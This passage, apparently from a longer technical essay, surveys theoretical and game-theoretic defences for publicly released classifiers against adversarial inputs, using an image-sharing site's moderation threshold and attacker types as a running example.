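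1. Draw a table with a row for every attacker of size about √S and a column for every defender of that size. In each cell, write the probability that the defender labels the attacker's input correctly, plus the defender's success at telling it from an ordinary input. The attacker wants a small total and the defender wants a large one.
2. Let both sides choose at random among their options, like the deployer who picked between two classifiers by a secret coin flip. A theorem of von Neumann's guarantees that the table then has a single value. The attacker can keep the total from rising above it, and the defender can keep the total from falling below it.
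3. Each side can get close to this value by mixing only about √S circuits. Each circuit has a size of about √S, so one circuit that contains them all has a size of about S. This step is the source of the quadratic gap.
4. If the value is low, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it is high, the developer publishes an ordinary trained model f and uses the defender's mixture, B, to flag inputs. A private coin toss decides between two checks. On heads, the rule flags whatever B flags, and on tails, it flags any input on which B and f disagree.

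The last check works because a classification input has only one correct label, so a disagreement means that B or f is wrong. For tasks where two different answers could both be good, such as writing a poem, Gluch and colleagues construct an example that has neither a defence nor a transferable attack when the gap in computing is slightly less than quadratic.

### What a real release would get

The general defence needs too much computing to be practical. Suppose that training a classifier takes a circuit of 10¹⁸ gates. The theorem then requires S to be about 3 × 10⁴¹, and the defence may need a circuit of roughly that size. At 10¹⁸ gates a second, running it would take about 10¹⁶ years. The guarantee would cover attackers with up to three times the computing of the original training run, and a well-funded attacker with years to work offline could exceed that. The proof also shows that a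 good mixture exists without giving a practical way to find it.

The guaranteed error rates are also weak. In a simplified version of the theorem, a single parameter sets all the bounds. If it is 0.01, the published model is wrong on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs, with a probability of at least 99%. But an attacker can make it wrong on nearly 25% of their own inputs without violating the robustness condition. The attacker can cause an even higher error rate if the rule flags their inputs at a rate that differs from the ordinary one by 0.005 percentage points, because the defence then counts as successful on the grounds that the attacker's inputs are distinguishable from ordinary ones. If the rule flags 5% of ordinary inputs, a deployer would need about 76 million of the attacker's inputs to detect this difference with reasonable confidence.

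Both conditions concern averages, but a troll on the image-sharing site needs to get only one prohibited picture through. The definition also has no confidence threshold and doesn't limit how many ordinary inputs the rule may flag.

A private string can't be included in the public download, so each deployer would have to receive one separately or generate their own. If the developer sends strings to anyone who asks, attackers can request them too.

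Gluch and colleagues show that spending extra computation on each input after it arrives can help with generative tasks. For classification it adds little in principle, because the defender could put the same computation into the flagging rule and get an ordinary adversarial defence of about the same total size.

### Detection and classification at half the distance

Stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker has to stay within a distance ε of a real picture. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, any defense that detects such attacks up to distance ε can be turned into one that labels the altered pictures correctly up to distance ε/2.

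In this result, a detector is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust on a picture x if it labels x correctly and gives every input within ε of x either the correct label or none. The image site's classifier is a detector because it abstains when its confidence is below 0.9. It fails on x if it mislabels x, sends x to a reviewer, or makes a confident error on any input within ε of x.

Tramèr constructs a classifier that never abstains from any given detector. If the detector labels the input, the classifier gives the same label. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for another input that the detector does label, and uses that label. If it finds none, it guesses.

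Suppose inputs are points on a line, ε is 4, and a prohibited picture sits at 0. The detector labels points from −1 to 1 "prohibited" and abstains elsewhere between −4 and 4. An attacker moves the picture to 2. The detector abstains there, so the classifier searches from 0 to 4 and finds only the label "prohibited". It can't find a wrong label, because every point it searches is within 4 of the original, where the detector is never wrong. It always finds a label, because the search includes the original picture. So the new classifier is robust up to a distance of 2 on every picture where the detector is robust up to 4.

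The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that abstains whenever the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of the input. If an attacker moves a picture by ε, the point halfway between the original and the altered version is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector either labels the altered picture correctly or abstains.

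Searching a ball in 150,528 dimensions is intractable, so nobody would run either construction on real photographs. Tramèr uses the first one to check other researchers' claims. One published detector was claimed to be robust on 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures for ℓ₂ changes of up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that is robust on 75% of them at 1.45. The best classifier at the time was robust on 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The implied classifiers are inefficient, and an inefficient classifier might be easier to build than an efficient one. But Tramèr knows of no way to turn extra computing into robustness, and there is growing evidence that robustness is limited by a lack of training data. A more likely explanation for the detectors' high reported robustness is that most of their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks.

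A deployer can apply the same check to a confidence threshold. A claim that a threshold prevents confident errors on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures for ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255 implies that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists. The best classifier in Bunzel's collection has 75.28% robust accuracy.

The argument works only with a true distance, meaning one where going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The size of a sticker placed on a picture isn't such a distance, so the result doesn't cover sticker attacks.

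### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same label to every input within a distance ε of a given input. One way to get a certificate is to limit how quickly the logits can change. Suppose a developer builds the image site's classifier so that the gap between its two logits changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ₂ distance. A prohibited picture whose "prohibited" logit is 3 higher than the other then keeps its label up to a distance of 1.5. A confident error requires the gap to change by 5.2, so none exists within a distance of 2.6.

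A proof of robustness holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how much computing power they have. Someone with the weights can check the proof but can't produce an attack it rules out, so publishing the weights doesn't weaken it.

Developers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier provably labels correctly throughout the ball. The best certified classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. At the same distance, the best classifier without certificates labeled about 79% of pictures correctly under known attacks. These figures date from 2020 and 2021, but they show how much lower the provable share can be. Results for a certified detector also fit the factor of two closely. It reached 37% at 8/255, where the reduction predicts 39%, and 32% at 16/255, where the reduction predicts 33%.

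A certified accuracy of 39% gives no proof for the other 61% of pictures. Some of those may be safe, but an attacker who can choose the starting picture will look among them first. A certificate also assumes that the original label stays correct for every picture within the certified distance. This assumption can be false when the distance is large, as it was for the altered handwritten digits.

The certificate gives no protection outside the ball. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of explicit images that real spammers had altered conspicuously to evade filters, for example by laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

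A deployer also cannot prevent these errors by computing a certificate for each upload. Suppose a troll uploads a picture that breaks the site's rules, and the classifier scores "permitted" 6 higher than any other label. A valid certificate then proves that the classifier gives the same label to everything within a distance of 3, even though that label is wrong for the uploaded picture.

### When the attacker's set is larger than expected

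Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a way to describe the cost of assuming the wrong rules. The source threat model is the set of changes that the developer trains against, and the target threat model is the set that the attacker really uses. Let L be the expected loss on the worst allowed version of each picture, and let L̂ be the average over the developer's sample. The difference between what the developer measures and what happens in use is then

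L_target − L̂_source = (L_target − L_source) + (L_source − L̂_source)

The error rate a developer measures can differ from the rate under attack because of the threat-model generalisation gap and the sampling gap. For example, suppose the developer measures an error rate of 20% within a small norm ball. The true rate for that ball is 22%, and it rises to 60% when the attacker can also crop pictures. Of the total gap of 40 percentage points, 38 come from the wrong threat model and 2 from sampling. Testing more pictures would reduce only the sampling gap.

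If the attacker is no more capable than the developer assumed, the first bracket is zero or negative, so only the sampling gap can weaken the guarantee. That gap can be large if the sample is the training set. Tramèr notes that adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, far above its robust accuracy on new images.

To limit the first bracket, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part h that turns pictures into features and a last part g that turns features into scores. The variation V(h, T) is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures, where T is the target threat model. Their bound is

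L_target − L_source ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores.

Suppose the only feature is a picture's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer expected changes of up to 0.03 per pixel, but the attacker makes changes of up to 0.1. Two versions of the same picture can then differ in average brightness by at most 0.2. If σ is 2 and ρ is 1, the loss can rise by at most 0.4.

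A developer who doesn't know the target threat model can't calculate its variation. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, which bounds the target's variation using the source's. For average brightness, the target's variation is at most 0.2 and the source's at most 0.06, so the function could multiply the source's variation by 10/3. Cropping is harder because it can remove a bright sky from a picture, while small pixel changes hardly affect the picture's average brightness. The bound also needs a loss that changes gradually. A count of confident errors jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the developer would have to use a smoother loss instead.

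The bound suggests a way to train classifiers. Dai and colleagues added a penalty for variation in the features to an existing training method, and robust accuracy improved by 21% under attacks limited by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. This is evidence that reducing variation helps, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to untested attacks.

### Training against an attack program

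Sometimes a developer can't write down the allowed set but has a program that finds bad inputs in it. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) ask what a learner can achieve with only such a program. They begin with a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled picture and either returns an allowed version of it that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. Their simplest algorithm goes through the training pictures repeatedly, corrects the classifier each time the oracle finds an error, and stops after a full pass without one.

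How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers. This is the largest number of mistakes that anyone can force on the best possible learner, if the learner finds out the right answer after each mistake and some classifier in the class is always right. For a choice among 1,024 cut-offs on a line, the dimension is 10, because the learner can always guess the middle cut-off and rule out half of those that remain with each mistake. With about a million cut-offs the dimension is 20, and with infinitely many it is infinite. Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect oracle exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

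The same number limits how often a live attacker can succeed if the defender sees every successful attack, learns the true label and replaces the classifier. In the example, the attacker can succeed at most 10 times, whatever method they use. A developer could do this for a model on its own servers. With a released classifier, the attacker can reuse one success against every deployer who hasn't installed the update.

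Perfect oracles are rarely available, so Montasser and colleagues also consider an imperfect attack program. In their "train-then-ship" approach, the developer finishes all the defensive work before release. The developer runs the program against the current classifier, using a new picture each time, and corrects the classifier whenever an attack succeeds. The developer then publishes the first version that survives a long enough run of attacks.

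With 1,024 cut-offs, the learner makes at most 10 corrections and so tries at most 11 classifiers. Suppose the developer wants to be 95% sure that the program will fool the published classifier less than 1% of the time. If the program fools a classifier at least 1% of the time, the probability that the classifier survives 537 attacks is at most 0.99⁵³⁷, or about 0.0045. Across all 11 classifiers, the chance that any such classifier survives its 537 attacks is at most 5%. The procedure needs at most 11 × 537 = 5,907 labelled pictures.

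This guarantee covers only the program used in training, and only if the program doesn't adapt over time. The theorem also assumes that some classifier in the class withstands every attack by the program. A different program could fool the published classifier far more often, even under the same rules about allowed inputs. If a developer trains against small pixel changes, the theorem gives no guarantee against an attacker who crops the picture. The guarantee is still an improvement on standard adversarial training, for which Montasser and colleagues could find no formal guarantee on new pictures attacked with the same program.

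### Any input, but only after seeing it

Goldwasser and colleagues remove the limits on how far the attacker can change an input, what method they use and how much computing they have. The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows everything about h and the learner's algorithm, then takes n ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like with anything. Finally, the learner sees the resulting test inputs without labels and decides which to classify and which to refuse.

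With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learner gets at most a share ε* of the test inputs wrong, and would have refused at most a share ε* of the original ordinary inputs, where

ε* = √[(2d/n) log₂(2n)] + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A class of cut-offs has a VC dimension of 1. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, ε* is 5.4%.

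To decide what to refuse, the learner searches for a rival classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε* of the test inputs. It refuses every input on which the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no such rival. The theorem assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the class, so that rule is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε* of the answered inputs, the search would have found a rival and continued.

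The learner has to see the test inputs because an attacker can repeat a single error. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, all the training examples are labeled "no", and the true label is "yes" in a small gap between two of them. The attacker sends 500 points from that gap. To be safe, a rule fixed in advance would have to refuse to classify points in every gap, which would rule out most ordinary inputs. A learner that sees 500 points crowded into one gap can refuse only those.

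A developer can't do this before publishing the weights, but a deployer can do it afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day, flagging the images it refuses to classify for inspection, and blocking the offensive ones later. But on a day with 10,000 uploads, a bound of 5.4% allows up to 541 wrong answers, and one troll's picture could easily be among them. A reviewer could also have to inspect every input an attacker adds. If 400 of the 10,000 uploads come from an attacker, the guarantee allows as many as 941 refusals.

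For neural networks, the bound is probably too weak to use. If a network had a VC dimension of 10 million, n would have to exceed about 600 million before ε* fell below 100%, and 300 billion before it fell below 5%. A better algorithm can't remove the need for large samples in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the numbers of labelled examples and test inputs any learner needs both grow in proportion to d/ε², where ε is the total rate of errors and refusals allowed.

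## Choosing a defence without knowing the attacker's goal

Even with a guarantee against unknown attack methods, a deployer would still have to choose which errors to prevent. The image-sharing site has to set its threshold before it knows who will attack it. It might face any of three attacker types, which differ in their goals: E (evasion), F (false alarms) and R (needless reviews). Each type combines a goal, the attacker's knowledge and means, and a payoff, which is a number for how much the attacker gains from each outcome.

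A higher threshold hinders E and F but helps R, because it sends more images to reviewers. The table gives invented figures for the site's average loss from one attack, in the units of the site's cost table, where a review costs 1.

| Attacker type | Loss at a low threshold | Loss at a high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| E, wants prohibited images published | 60 | 20 |
| F, wants permitted images blocked | 40 | 15 |
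| R, wants reviewers flooded | 5 | 50 |

### Three ways to choose

A deployer who can say how likely each type is has a prior, a probability for every type on the list. The natural choice is then the threshold d with the lowest expected loss,

Σ p(θ) × L(d, θ)

where p(θ) is the probability of type θ and L(d, θ) is the loss in the table. With a prior of 0.5 for E and 0.25 each for F and R, the low threshold costs 41.25 on average and the high one 26.25. With a prior of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the low threshold costs 19.5 and the high one 40.5, so the choice reverses.

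The prior need not be precise. The high threshold is better whenever 40p(E) + 25p(F) exceeds 45p(R), where R denotes flooders. If all other attackers are type E, the choice changes when flooders reach 47% of attackers. If all the others are type F, it changes at 36%. The high threshold is therefore better if flooders make up less than a third of attackers and worse if they make up more than half, whatever the mix of E and F.

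A deployer who doesn't know the probabilities can only compare the worst type for each threshold. The worst type is E at the low threshold, with a loss of 60, and R at the high threshold, with a loss of 50. The high threshold is therefore the minimax choice, the one that makes the worst loss as small as possible.

Both methods take the losses as given, although the losses depend on what attackers decide to do. A deployer can instead model that decision using adversarial risk analysis. The deployer assigns probabilities to the attacker's payoffs and beliefs, uses them to forecast what the attacker will do, and chooses the best response.

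### The Bayesian Stackelberg game

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it and picks the best reply. The leader knows the follower's payoffs in the basic version, but in a Bayesian Stackelberg game the leader has only a list of possible follower types and a prior over them. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the order of play.

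1. The leader commits to a mixed strategy x, which gives each of the leader's actions a probability.
2. Chance draws the follower's type θ from the prior.
3. The follower sees x, but not the action that will come of it, and makes the reply a_θ(x) that is best for type θ.
4. The leader draws an action from x, and both sides collect their payoffs.

The leader wants the x that maximises Σ p(θ) × u(x, a_θ(x)), where u is the leader's expected payoff. If two replies are equally good for the follower, the usual assumption, which may seem generous to a defender, is that the follower picks the one the leader prefers. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) point out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* that this assumption guarantees that an equilibrium exists, while the pessimistic assumption does not.

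Security researchers use this game because defenders usually have to act first. Sengupta and Kambhampati assume that every attacker type knows the defender's policy, since the defender has to deploy a system before anyone can attack it. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the same game to electricity networks whose operators don't know an attacker's abilities or intentions beforehand.

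The game fits a released classifier for the same reason, except that step 4 has no hidden draw, because publishing the weights shows attackers which action the developer chose. Only a deployer can add a hidden draw, for example by picking a threshold at random for each upload.

Publishing the weights can also rule out one type of attacker, the one who still has to find the boundary between the labels. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies a classifier that may abstain on a fixed share of inputs, say 30%, and faces two kinds of adversary. A gaming adversary knows the boundary and wants an input accepted close to it, so the best defence is to abstain near the boundary. A learning adversary is trying to find the boundary, and abstaining near it is then the worst policy, because every abstention reveals that the boundary is close. In the least favourable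 cases, locating the boundary to within an error ε takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε if the abstentions are random, but only to log(1/ε) if they cluster at the boundary.

Anyone who downloads a released classifier already knows its decision boundary. The deployer therefore has little reason to hide the boundary from adversaries trying to learn it, and can abstain on inputs near it, for example by using a confidence threshold. Hiding the boundary and abstaining near it conflict again if the deployer has privately fine-tuned the model.

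### Choosing at random

The minimax choice between the two thresholds has a worst loss of 50. If the site uses the low threshold for a random 35% of uploads and the high one for the rest, its expected loss is 34 against E, 23.75 against F and 34.25 against R. The worst expected loss is therefore about 34, and no other mixture lowers it noticeably.

This works only if attackers can't see the draw. If the site drew a threshold each morning, a few test uploads would reveal it. E could then attack only on low-threshold days, causing a loss of 60, and R only on high-threshold days, causing a loss of 50. The site needs to draw a new threshold for every upload and, as with any randomised defence, limit repeats. E can also aim for a confidence above both thresholds, so the site should measure its losses against an attacker who does.

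A deployer can also randomise over classifiers. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) trained three networks to classify handwritten digits and treated the choice among them as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The user is either an attacker or an ordinary user who wants the right answer, and the prior probability of each determines how much accuracy on unattacked digits counts. The researchers prepared an attack for each network and ran every attack against all three. The table shows the percentage of attacked digits that each network still classified correctly.

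| Network in use | Attack made for the convolutional network | Attack made for the feed-forward network | Attack made for the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Feed-forward | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

An attacker who knows which network is in use can reduce its accuracy to 11.6% or less. Choosing among the three networks at random with equal probability raises the worst-case accuracy to 24.5%. These figures imply that the best mixture uses the convolutional network about 27% of the time, the feed-forward one 6% and the recurrent one 67%. This mixture is 29.2% accurate against each of the three attacks and 98.8% accurate on ordinary digits, compared with 99.1% for the convolutional network alone. Sengupta and colleagues warn that choosing with equal probability can be less secure than using a single network, because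 it uses the most vulnerable networks as often as the others.

The 29.2% figure applies only to the attacks in the table. Someone with copies of all three networks could search for one change to an input that fools them all, much as white-box attackers beat the randomised defences that Sharad and colleagues tested.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) computed mixed strategies for a related game, in which the attacker prepares inputs on a substitute model. The defender should use an undefended classifier between 0.83% and 21.53% of the time, depending on the attack and the dataset. Presumably this stops attackers from preparing only for the defended classifier.

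### The best classifier against unknown payoffs

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, ask how a defender should act when any classifier is allowed. The defender receives items such as emails or card payments. A fixed share of them are attacks, and each attacker has a type i, with prior probability p_i. A type-i attacker who submits item v gains U_i(v) if the classifier misses it and loses D_i(v) if the classifier flags it. The defender's loss equals the attacker's gain, and the defender also incurs a loss for every ordinary item flagged by mistake.

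They prove that the defender's equilibrium strategy is a min-max strategy, meaning that it gives the best result the defender can guarantee whatever each type of attacker does. The defender's loss from false alarms depends on the classifier and on ordinary traffic, so nothing the attacker submits can change it. Adding that loss to the attacker's payoff therefore doesn't change the attacker's choices, but it makes the two sides' payoffs exact opposites. In such a zero-sum game, each side's equilibrium strategy is the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender also loses nothing by announcing the strategy first, as long as the random draw stays hidden.

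The guarantee covers the worst that each type of attacker can do, but the calculation still depends on the prior, which sets how much weight each type gets.

To find the strategy, the defender chooses a cap G_i on what each type can gain. If the classifier flags v with probability π, a type-i attacker expects to gain U_i(v) − π[U_i(v) + D_i(v)]. Keeping this at or below G_i for every type requires

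π(v) = the largest value over all types i of [U_i(v) − G_i] / [U_i(v) + D_i(v)]

or zero if that value is negative. The defender then needs to find only one number per type. Lower caps cost more in false alarms, and the prior determines which caps are worth paying for. If the prior is wrong the caps will be badly chosen, but no type can gain more than its own cap. A deployer can put the rule into practice by drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each item and flagging the item if π(v) is at least that large.

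Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the rule with 284,807 real card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. A thief gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. To cap the thief's expected gain from any payment at €70, the bank should block a €700 payment with probability 0.9 and a €100 payment with probability 0.3, and let any payment under €70 through.

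The right cap depends on what a false alarm costs. When blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of the payment's value, the best rule flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time. When it cost 7.4%, the best rule flagged them about 10% of the time, which implies a cap of around €630.

This model suits type E. It does not fit type F, which uses permitted images, because it treats those images as ordinary traffic that no attacker controls. It also has no review queue for R to flood.

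### Simulating the attacker's decision

The games above assume that both sides know most of each other's payoffs and probabilities. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) consider this unrealistic for security, where people hide such information. Their method, based on adversarial risk analysis, takes only the defender's point of view.

Suppose a spam filter receives a message x′. A spammer may have written it that way, or may have started from a different message x and added innocent words. The filter should call x′ spam if

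S × P(spam) × Σ P(x | spam) × P(x → x′) > H × P(legitimate) × P(x′ | legitimate)

The sum runs over every message x that a spammer could have turned into x′, including x′ itself, and P(x → x′) is the probability that the spammer would choose to do so. S is how much better it is to catch a spam message than to miss it, and H is how much better it is to deliver a legitimate message than to block it.

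For example, suppose half of all mail is spam and S equals H. The words of x′ appear in 1% of unaltered spam and 2% of legitimate mail, so a filter that ignores attackers delivers it. But another 10% of spam differs from x′ only in lacking the word "meeting", and the defender thinks 70% of those spammers would add it. If spammers who already have x′ don't change it, the left side is 0.5 × (0.01 + 0.07), or 0.04, and the right side is 0.01, so the message is four times as likely to be spam as not.

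The 70% comes from simulating the spammer.

1. Draw the spammer's payoffs, costs and appetite for risk from distributions that express the defender's uncertainty.
2. Draw the spammer's beliefs about how likely the filter is to catch each possible version of the message.
3. Work out which version this spammer would send.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often x becomes x′.

Step 2 is the hardest to justify. The spammer's beliefs about the filter depend on what the spammer thinks the filter's owner expects, which depends on the owner's beliefs about the spammer, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one round and centre the spammer's beliefs on the filter's estimated probability that the message is spam. Publishing the weights makes this step easier, because an attacker can then run the classifier and needs to guess little about it.

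They tested the method on 4,601 emails, recording only whether each of 54 words was present. They compared it with naive Bayes, a simple standard filter, on messages that a simulated spammer had altered. For the tests with two added words, they used a faster, approximate version.

| Emails and attack | Accuracy of naive Bayes | Accuracy with simulated attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Main collection, one added word | 76.1% | 91.9% |
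| Main collection, up to two words | 72.4% | 90.4% |
| Enron-Spam, up to two words | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Ling-Spam, up to two words | 80.0% | 95.8% |

On the last two collections, naive Bayes missed all the altered spam, and it scored 80% on Ling-Spam only because most of those messages are legitimate. For the one-word test, the published results list naive Bayes as blocking 68.0% of legitimate mail, but this is probably a misprint, since only 6.8% fits its accuracy. The new filter blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail and missed 17.7% of spam.

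These tests favoured the defender, because the simulated spammer's payoffs were at the centre of the distributions the filter assumed. When Naveiro and colleagues moved the spammer's beliefs away from the assumed ones, the filter's accuracy stayed above 87%. A version of the filter that assumed exact knowledge of those beliefs did worse when the deviations were large and about as well when they were small. The spammer also seems to have chosen words using a formula for the filter's spam score, whereas an attacker with a released copy could test words on the finished filter.

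Part of the improvement depends on the assumption that spammers will alter their messages. The simulated spammer almost always adds a word, because doing so takes little effort, so the filter treats a message that looks like unaltered spam as more likely to be legitimate. This reduces false alarms, but a spammer who sent the original message might benefit.

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the method to more labels and to neural networks in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*. Their malware classifier used 76 features to sort programs into three kinds of malware and a harmless class. Its accuracy was 68% without attacks and 52% when an attacker could change one feature. Simulating the attacker raised accuracy under attack to 66%. Accuracy stayed at 52% with a simpler defence that treated every possible original program as equally likely, so the benefit came from modelling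 what the attacker would want.

Listing every picture that an image could have come from is impractical, so Gallego and colleagues simulate attacks while training the network, drawing the size and number of the attacker's steps at random. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops this idea by replacing the single worst attack of conventional adversarial training with a probability distribution over attacks. The table gives the paper's accuracy results on handwritten digits, with changes of ℓ₂ size up to 2.

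| Attacks used in training | Unaltered digits | Digits under a 50-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| One-step attacks | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with random noise | 96% | 67% |
| Random mixture of several attacks | 97% | 70% |

Most of the gain came from adding noise to a single kind of attack, and the mixture added only three points. The mixture also included gradient attacks like the one in the test. Training on one-step attacks is a weak baseline, so 14% understates what conventional methods can do. More importantly for a deployer, the distribution mostly covers attackers' methods, while E, F and R differ in their goals.

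### Where a prior could come from

A developer about to release a new classifier has no record of attacks on it, and experts are unlikely to predict them reliably. Sengupta and Kambhampati call it impractical to expect security experts to specify a game's payoffs in advance, and propose learning a policy by playing against simulated attackers. But someone still has to decide which attackers to simulate and what they gain.

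Deployers do have records, but these overrepresent attacks that are easy to notice. A flood of reviews is obvious, while a site may never discover a prohibited image that passes with high confidence. Suppose the true shares of E, F and R are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the site notices 20% of E's attacks, half of F's and all of R's. Its records will show shares of 21%, 26% and 53%. Under the recorded shares, the low threshold looks better, with an expected loss of 25.8 against 34.5 for the high threshold. Under the true shares, the high threshold is better, with an expected loss of 26.25 against 41.25.

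Learning from experience is also difficult when a deployer sees what attackers do but not what they want. An altered holiday photograph that scores 0.55 for "prohibited" could be a success for R or a failure for F. Bollini and colleagues prove that when the leader sees only the follower's actions and doesn't know the types' payoffs, there are games in which any learning method falls short of the best commitment by a total on the order of 2^(2L), where L is the number of bits needed to write down each payoff. With 32-bit payoffs, that is about 2^64. If the leader learns the follower's type after each round, the total shortfall over T rounds can be kept to roughly √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Investigating who was behind an attack, and why, is therefore much more useful to a deployer than just counting attacks.

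### Attackers who know the prior

If every attacker has a fixed goal, knowing the site's prior doesn't help them. A spammer who learns that the site expects spammers still wants to send spam. The prior fails when attackers can change their goal or decide whether to attack after seeing the defence. Someone who only wants to hurt the site will see the high threshold and flood the reviewers, causing a loss of 50. The expected loss of 26.25 no longer applies, because the choice of threshold has changed the mixture of attackers.

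Updating the prior from past attacks doesn't solve this. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) shows how an attacker can mislead a defender who relies on past frequencies by choosing when to act as each type. On the image site, suppose the deployer always uses the threshold that would have been best against all attacks so far. One hostile group attacks as E (evasion) whenever the threshold is low and as R (flooding) whenever it is high. The site then loses about 55 per attack in the long run. It would have lost about 34 per attack against the same sequence if it had kept either threshold throughout.

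*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives each attacker type a prior weight, but it judges a deployer's risk by the best response of the worst type on the list, because the defender can't assume that the attacker is mild.

### The price of caution

Randomly choosing the low threshold 35% of the time protects the site whatever the prior is, but its expected loss is higher than that of the best choice for a known prior. The loss is 31.5 instead of 26.25 with the first prior, and 33.15 instead of 19.5 with the second, in which 70% of attackers are flooders. A deployer with good evidence that most attackers are flooders would be accepting a much larger expected loss to protect against the other types.

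Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticise worst-case models as too pessimistic because an attacker's aims are seldom the exact opposite of the defender's. In their model, the attacker earns a reward from each attack and incurs a fixed penalty if caught. Yet they find that this game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one, and that the defender has to randomise over thresholds on the attacker's reward. Their objection is therefore stronger against models that ignore attackers' gains than against minimax reasoning that includes them.

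Mistakes about the attacker can also cause large losses. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) studies people who change their own details to get a favourable decision, when the decision-maker can choose a classifier only once. Suppose half of a lender's applicants deserve a loan and score 60, the rest don't and score 59.5, and the lender assumes everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. Under that assumption, a pass mark of 69.8 separates the two groups perfectly. If applicants can raise their scores by 10.5 points, they all pass, and the lender is wrong about half of them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that any error in the assumed costs of changing one's details can do this much damage for some population. They recommend minimising the worst loss over a set of plausible costs.

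The proof uses populations chosen to make the error as harmful as possible, so most real errors would do less damage. Still, like the decision-maker in the proof, a developer who publishes weights has only one attempt, because the developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

A deployer can apply the same compromise to priors. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) calculates a robust risk by taking the worst case over a set of plausible attacker mixtures. If the image site considers only its two priors plausible, it should use the low threshold about 40% of the time. Its expected loss is then about 32 under either prior, slightly below the 34 it can guarantee against every possible mixture.

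Attackers may also not be perfectly rational. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) models attackers who usually, but not always, prefer the better option. Among the attackers it studies, a moderately confused one does the most damage, more than a perfectly rational one. This is probably because some defences work by steering the attacker towards a harmless choice, and a confused attacker is harder to steer. Minimax strategies don't have this weakness, because their guarantee holds however the attacker behaves.

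### A goal missing from the list

A worst-case calculation covers only the attacker types the site has considered. Suppose the site overlooked type D, who wants to delay other people's news photographs by pushing them into the review queue on an important day. The site loses 10 to D at the low threshold and 90 at the high one. If it uses the low threshold 35% of the time, it would lose 62 to D, well above the worst case of 34 it calculated without D. Had the site included D, it would have used the low threshold 58% of the time, with a worst case of about 43.

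Leaving out a rare type does less harm to a deployer who minimises expected loss. If 5% of attackers are type D and the rest follow the first prior, the high threshold's expected loss rises from 26.25 to 29.4, but it is still the better choice. However, Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero, so a deployer who gives a type zero prior probability will never learn to expect it, however many such attacks occur. One remedy is to include an "other" type with a small probability and pessimistic losses at every threshold.

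The published methods have gaps of this kind. Naveiro et al. and Gallego et al. consider only attackers who disguise malicious items as harmless ones, which is E's goal. Naveiro et al. explain how to add F's goal by also summing over the legitimate messages that an attacker could have turned into x′, while Gallego et al. leave it for future work. Until a filter accounts for F, its defence against E may even help F, because a filter that suspects any message a spammer could have disguised will also suspect a legitimate message that someone has altered to look like disguised spam.

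### Attackers who choose among deployers

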